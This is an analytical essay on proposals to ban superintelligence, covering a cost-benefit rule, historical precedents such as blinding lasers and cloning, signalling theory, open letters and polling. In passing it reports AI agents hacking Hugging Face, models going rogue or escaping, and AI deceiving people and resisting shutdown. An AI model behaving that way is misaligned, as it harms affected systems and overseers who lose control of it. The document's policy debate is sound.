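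The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution about assuming either fast or slow progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the project's scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75% by July, and in November they calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong, but Erdil's more sceptical view still implies a one in five chance within about two years.

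### The cost of an idle ban

The tension that Mowshowitz saw in Krishnan's remarks applies to sceptics in general. If the statement's loudest critics are right that superintelligence will not arrive in the next few years, he wrote on thezvi, then for those years "any reasonable implementation would not pause or substantially impact AI development". Sceptics therefore have trouble arguing both that superintelligence is far away and that banning it would be very harmful now.

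The dilemma weakens LeCun's objection more than Ball's. A ban limited to the statement's definition would leave LeCun's company free to build most of what he expects to be possible for years to come. Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, and he objects mainly to how a law would define it.

Sceptics can avoid the dilemma by pointing to the laws legislators have proposed, since a badly drafted ban restricts present work however distant superintelligence is. The US bill lists precursor traits and pauses large models, so it would restrict work from the day it took effect. Supporters who want early triggers therefore can't defend them with Mowshowitz's argument, and have to argue that the danger is close enough to justify those restrictions.

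The decision to act early can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before a later ban could take effect, *H* the harm that an earlier ban would avert if it did, and *C* the cost of holding the ban in the meantime. A government should adopt the ban now if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

*p* covers the time it takes for a law to pass and take effect, as well as the time spent waiting for better evidence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025.

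Suppose that if legislators wait, no ban can take effect before 2029. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing one, and that a ban would halve that chance. *H* is then $5 trillion. A narrow ban might cost $20 billion over the two years, mostly for regulators and legal advice, while one that stopped much current work might cost $2 trillion.

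| Chance of arrival before 2029 | Expected harm averted | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, close to Kokotajlo's view | $2.5 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |
| 20%, Erdil's view | $1 trillion | Adopt | Wait |
| 1% | $50 billion | Adopt | Wait |

With these figures, the narrow ban is worth adopting if the chance of arrival is above 0.4%, and the broad ban if it is above 40%. A short timeline can therefore justify even a broad ban, but if the timeline is long, the case for acting now depends on keeping the law narrow.

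The result depends even more on how dangerous superintelligence would be than on when it might arrive. If superintelligence had only a 0.01% chance of causing the disaster, which is Ball's offhand figure for an AI takeover, *H* would fall to $5 billion. Then even the narrow ban would fail the test, including if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

The rule has weaknesses. With a large enough *H*, it can justify a law against almost anything, so a government should want some evidence for *p* beyond the fact that nobody can rule the technology out. For superintelligence, the evidence is that well-funded companies are trying to build it and their systems are improving quickly. A government should also subtract from *H* any benefits that the ban would delay. Legislators who wait may learn enough to write a better law, though they could also amend an early one.

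Registering chips and training inspectors in advance would also reduce *p*, because a later ban could then take effect sooner.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

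Carmakers and refiners came to rely on leaded petrol despite early warnings, and regulators took decades to remove it. Researchers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and doctors were warning about the compound within a few years. American regulators did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

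Ball prefers to learn from experience before regulating, which avoids regulating in ignorance but risks waiting until the industry has become too important to stop. Superintelligence is still at a stage when a ban is easier, since no business or hospital depends on it. But the general-purpose models that lead towards it already have customers, investors and lobbyists, so a ban on precursors gets harder to pass every year.

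A late ban may also be harder to enforce, because developers will need less hardware by then. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, warns that time to act is running out.

Collingridge advised people who have to decide in ignorance to prefer choices they can correct later. This favours a ban with a workable way to lift it, because a legislature can repeal a law but might be unable to shut down a superintelligence. Ball's fear that early rules become entrenched also applies to a ban, which could outlive its purpose and deprive people of cures for decades. That would be a serious loss, but later generations could still lift the ban.

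### Bans that came before the technology

Governments have sometimes banned a technology before anyone used it widely. In October 1995 they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising one such weapon, and the US Army had been developing a laser that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled that project the same month, and more than 100 countries have since joined the protocol.

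The protocol required much less than a ban on superintelligence would. It prohibits using blinding lasers in war and transferring them, but not developing them. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, because the rule covers only weapons designed to blind. They also had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up little.

Britain banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a person. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb, with up to ten years in prison. The law is a closer precedent for the two AI bills because it threatened scientists with prison for something nobody had yet done. It also shows that a legislature can act quickly when it agrees on the aim. But the offence was a single physical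 act that any court could recognise, and researchers could still work on cloned embryos in the laboratory under licence. AI development has no comparable boundary, because the same training run can improve a useful product and bring superintelligence closer.

Governments at the Hague peace conference of 1899 agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. The American delegation wanted the time limit because better aircraft might make such attacks useful. When the conference met again in 1907, several major powers, including France and Germany, refused to renew the ban. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. Governments had readily given up a weapon that barely worked, but many lost interest in the ban once aircraft improved.

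## Whether signing a call for a ban costs or achieves anything

Critics conclude that signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* are cheap talk, meaning messages that people can send without losing anything or committing to anything. Signing the statement binds nobody, unlike the 1899 agreement not to bomb from balloons, which bound the governments that joined it for five years. Most of the signers do not build AI, so they would not lose their work under a ban. And because the statement contains no policy, they never have to defend a policy's drawbacks.

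### What a signature can tell anyone

The charge relies on two results from economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence studied employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability. A degree can persuade them that an applicant is able, even if the course was useless, as long as able people find it easier to complete. If a degree were equally easy for everyone, employers would learn nothing from it.

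In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that messages that are free to send can convey rough information when the sender and receiver want similar but not identical things. Suppose the danger of a technology is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A government wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger, and an expert who knows the danger wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter. The government would not believe an exact figure, because the expert would have a reason to exaggerate. The expert can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. An expert who wanted the rule to be at least 0.25 stricter could not credibly say anything about the danger. In this model, a vague warning may be the most that people with a known leaning can convey, so the statement's vagueness does not prove that it is empty.

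The same reasoning applies to signatures. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 public figures are committed to a ban, meaning they would accept real losses to get one. If 60% of the committed people and 60% of the others sign, the list has 600 names, of which 120 belong to committed people. That is 20%, the same share as among all 1,000, so a signature is no evidence of commitment. If only 10% of the uncommitted people sign, the list has 200 names, and 60% of them belong to committed people.

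A signature can therefore be informative even if signing requires little sacrifice, as long as people who do not mean it are less willing to sign. There is some evidence that signing does have drawbacks. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, Ishual describes circulating a similar sentence among AI safety researchers, some of whom agreed with it but declined to sign. They objected to ambiguous words, disliked the exposure, or wanted to save their political capital for later. But these drawbacks make a signature less informative, because they discourage careful people who do mean it.

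### The pause letter of 2023

The best test of the charge is the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, whose signers asked AI laboratories to pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", according to the excerpts in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The list was unreliable at first, and ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some supposed signers denied any involvement.

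No leading laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail.

Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July, and it released its first chatbot in November. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to catch up, so signing may have served Musk's commercial interests. He could also have been sincere, since somebody can want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone. He has since said that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Either way, nobody could have predicted from his signature what he would do, which is what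 critics mean by cheap talk.

The letter's failure is weaker evidence about the other signers, most of whom had no power to pause anything. Each laboratory that did have that power would have fallen behind its rivals by pausing first, and it could not tell from a list of names whether they would stop too.

### What different signers risk

Later calls for restraint attracted people with much more at stake.

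| Signers | What a ban would cost them | What signing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Almost nothing | Some ridicule |
| Academics | Perhaps some funding or company work | Their reputation, if the fears prove wrong |
| Politicians | Little personally | Attacks paid for by the industry |
| AI company employees | Jobs and the value of their shares | Retaliation, and conflict with colleagues |

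Celebrities' signatures are the least informative. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complaining about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements. The statement would leave such products legal. Famous names still attract attention, which may be why the organisers wanted them.

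An academic's signature is more useful as evidence of what they believe about the danger than of how much they would sacrifice. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to sign if superintelligence is dangerous as if it is not. If five experts judge independently and all sign, the odds of danger rise 32-fold, which would raise a reader's estimate of its probability from 10% to 78%. But if all five rely on the same argument, the later signatures add little evidence beyond the first.

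Politicians risk little with voters when they support something popular, but the AI industry can fund opposition to them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Politicians who have already passed such laws are therefore more credible when they sign a call for a ban. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the laboratories to work together to slow down. They thought such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

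Employees of AI companies usually have the most to lose. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter, current and former employees wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because someone who did not believe the warnings would be unlikely to take that risk.

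Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind took a smaller risk when they endorsed the US bill by name. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their support is more informative than an actor's because a ban would hurt their employers, but few employees have gone that far in public.

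Many more signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use only "if it ever becomes necessary". A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers from the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, which suggests that they saw some risk in being identified.

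The risk varied by company. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and Dario Amodei signed it, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their CEO. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). The lower rates may reflect greater risk, less agreement, or a larger share of staff who do not work on frontier AI. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

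The letter's mild request also made it easier for people with opposite aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague, Vie McCoy, signed while promising to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Nate Soares thought the text was still "softpedaling" the danger and objected to phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing important signers. Both men can be right, because a milder request attracts more signers but makes each signature weaker evidence of support for a ban.

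### The common-knowledge defence

Supporters of the 2025 statement reply that its critics have mistaken its purpose. In the exchange recorded by thezvi, the blogger Scott Alexander defended vague declarations of intent because they establish that people care, and others can then work out specific plans. Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and said that much work remained. Mowshowitz also thinks the statement is meant to create common knowledge, which requires many visible signatures but no detailed plan.

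The political scientist Michael Chwe explains in *Rational Ritual* (2001) why common knowledge can change what people do. One of his examples is Apple's launch of the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with existing computers, so a buyer would benefit from it only if many others bought it too. Super Bowl viewers knew that millions of other people were watching, whereas people who received an advertisement privately at home would not have known that everyone else had heard of the computer. Chwe also found that companies selling products of this kind tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and paid more per viewer.

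Opposition to superintelligence could work the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators privately favour a ban, but each will say so publicly only if at least 40 speak out together. If each believes that only ten colleagues agree, nobody speaks. Telling each the true number in private may not be enough, because they would still wonder whether the others had been told. A public list of 45 names would let all 60 speak safely.

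Ishual cites the US Senate's July 2025 vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws as an example of silence ending suddenly. The ban had looked likely to pass in some form, but once a compromise collapsed and senators could see that the measure was failing, they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Ishual also suggests conditional promises, in which people agree to sign once a certain number of their peers have. The Future of Life Institute apparently did something similar by securing prominent names before it circulated the statement more widely, according to a commenter on Ishual's post.

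This defence works better for legislators and voters than for companies. A legislator who wants a ban and fears only standing alone has every reason to follow through once others join. A company that expects to control its superintelligence still gains by breaking its word, even if everyone knows that everyone has signed. But public opinion could affect companies indirectly. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it.

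Ball answered that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He accepted that a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery made some sense, but thought the statement's supporters had avoided the hard part. The response to the US bill partly supports his view, since Gary Marcus and Brendan Steinhauser declined to back it even though both take the dangers seriously. Many people oppose superintelligence, but that does not show how many would accept prison sentences for possessing a model, or inspectors in data centres.

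Mowshowitz replied that building superintelligence shortly after it becomes possible "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. The reply is fair, because people who oppose the statement also rarely have to defend the drawbacks of what they prefer. But it doesn't help a legislator choose between plans.

By July 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed a more specific letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". OpenAI endorsed the letter, so he risked little by signing. His signature is still consistent with his earlier criticism, because the letter asks for tools rather than a prohibition.

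### From the statement to the bills

Legislators produced concrete plans within a year after the statement, the order Alexander recommended, but it is much harder to show that the statement caused those plans. When Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had signed the statement the previous October, so Axios either did not consider him prominent or did not count a signature as a demand for a law.

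The timing suggests that events mattered more than the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill more than ten months after the statement, but only 44 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces growing support for a slowdown to that attack, to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, and to Anthropic's own call for a way to pause. In August, Sanders asked the companies to pause, citing models that had gone rogue and the use of AI to create new viruses, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). His office again cited recent incidents when he announced the bill, along with the companies' unkept promises.

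"Pacing the Frontier" has a clearer link to what politicians did next, at least in one case. A week after it appeared, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also cited the escaped models, so the letter was only part of the reason. Even close observers learned something new from the letter about what the industry thought. Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo were surprised by how many employees had signed, and both became more optimistic.

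In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI did most of the visible campaigning. It drafted the bill and published the letter from MPs and peers to Andy Burnham. The Next Web lists signers including Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. They asked for "a coalition of the willing" to deal with the threat. The letter is itself an attempt to create common knowledge, since a cross-party list lets other MPs see that support would not isolate them. The government still declined to back the bill.

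The statement probably helped make a prohibition a familiar idea that legislators could adopt when the incidents came. It also gave policy researchers something to develop, and Scher and colleagues presented their draft treaty as one way to carry it out. But nobody can observe what Sanders and Sobel would have done without it.

### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute published its poll of 2,000 American adults three days before the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and finally that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics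 warned of extreme risks.

| Opinion on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Views the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives separate figures for the first two answers, which together make up the 64% that the institute advertises. Respondents who chose either one agree that nobody should build such a system now, but almost half of them would reject the statement's promise to lift the ban one day.

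The second answer is worded much like the statement's first condition, but it leaves out scientific consensus. It also leaves out public consent, and the question was about whether companies should develop the technology, not whether governments should prohibit it. On a separate question that comes closer to a policy, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. But respondents could support several approaches at once, and they liked "regulation like software" at least as much as the pause, so some were evidently agreeing with most of what they were offered.

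The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at 5%, which is too low because it counts only people who want AI developed "as quickly as possible". People who prefer normal business processes are also content with roughly the present arrangement, so 16% is a fairer estimate. That is still only a quarter of the number who want a ban or proof of safety first.

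The poll found more caution among people who knew more about AI. Among the highest scorers on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. The quiz's design partly explains this result, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. Respondents who considered themselves experts and those who used AI every day were less cautious.

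Answering a poll also commits respondents to nothing, and they did not have to choose between a ban and what they might lose under one. For example, 59% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so at least 23% must have accepted that reason while also wanting a halt or proof of safety. Their answers do not show whether they would still want those limits if China kept building.

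### Whether a call can backfire

Some people who share the signers' worries think that calls for a ban do harm. Ball has warned against negative polarisation, in which people take a position because their opponents hold the opposite one. Mowshowitz considers that warning a public service. He was pleased when the 2023 pause letter appeared but now thinks he was wrong. He believes the letter weakened the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed two months later, and that critics have since used it "as a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI. The critics assume that these people wanted a pause in 2023, although most of them did not.

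"Pacing the Frontier" seems to reflect this lesson. It avoids the words "pause", "slowdown" and "ban", a choice that Mowshowitz praised. But he also reports that many opponents ignored the distinction and attacked the letter as a step towards international tyranny. If critics treat every proposal as a ban, campaigners gain less from asking for something milder.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in the two weeks before the 2025 statement was published and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". However, Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The statement's demand for scientific consensus could therefore divide them even if the ban itself did not.

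The statement's organisers reduced the risk by recruiting Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as well as Susan Rice. The US bill has no such balance. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters in Congress want it to be a priority for Democrats who might run for president. A Republican who signed the statement may find it harder to support a ban that has become a Democratic campaign promise. But the old alliances have not yet disappeared, since Sanders and Bannon both attended an AI conference in September.

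A demand for a ban could also help moderates by making their proposals look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using online experiments about animal rights and climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, but the effect came from radical tactics such as property damage, not from radical aims. Signing a statement is hardly a radical tactic, so the experiments give little reason to expect the demand for a ban to help milder proposals or to ruin them. More than 1,300 AI company employees still signed a milder proposal within ten months of the statement.
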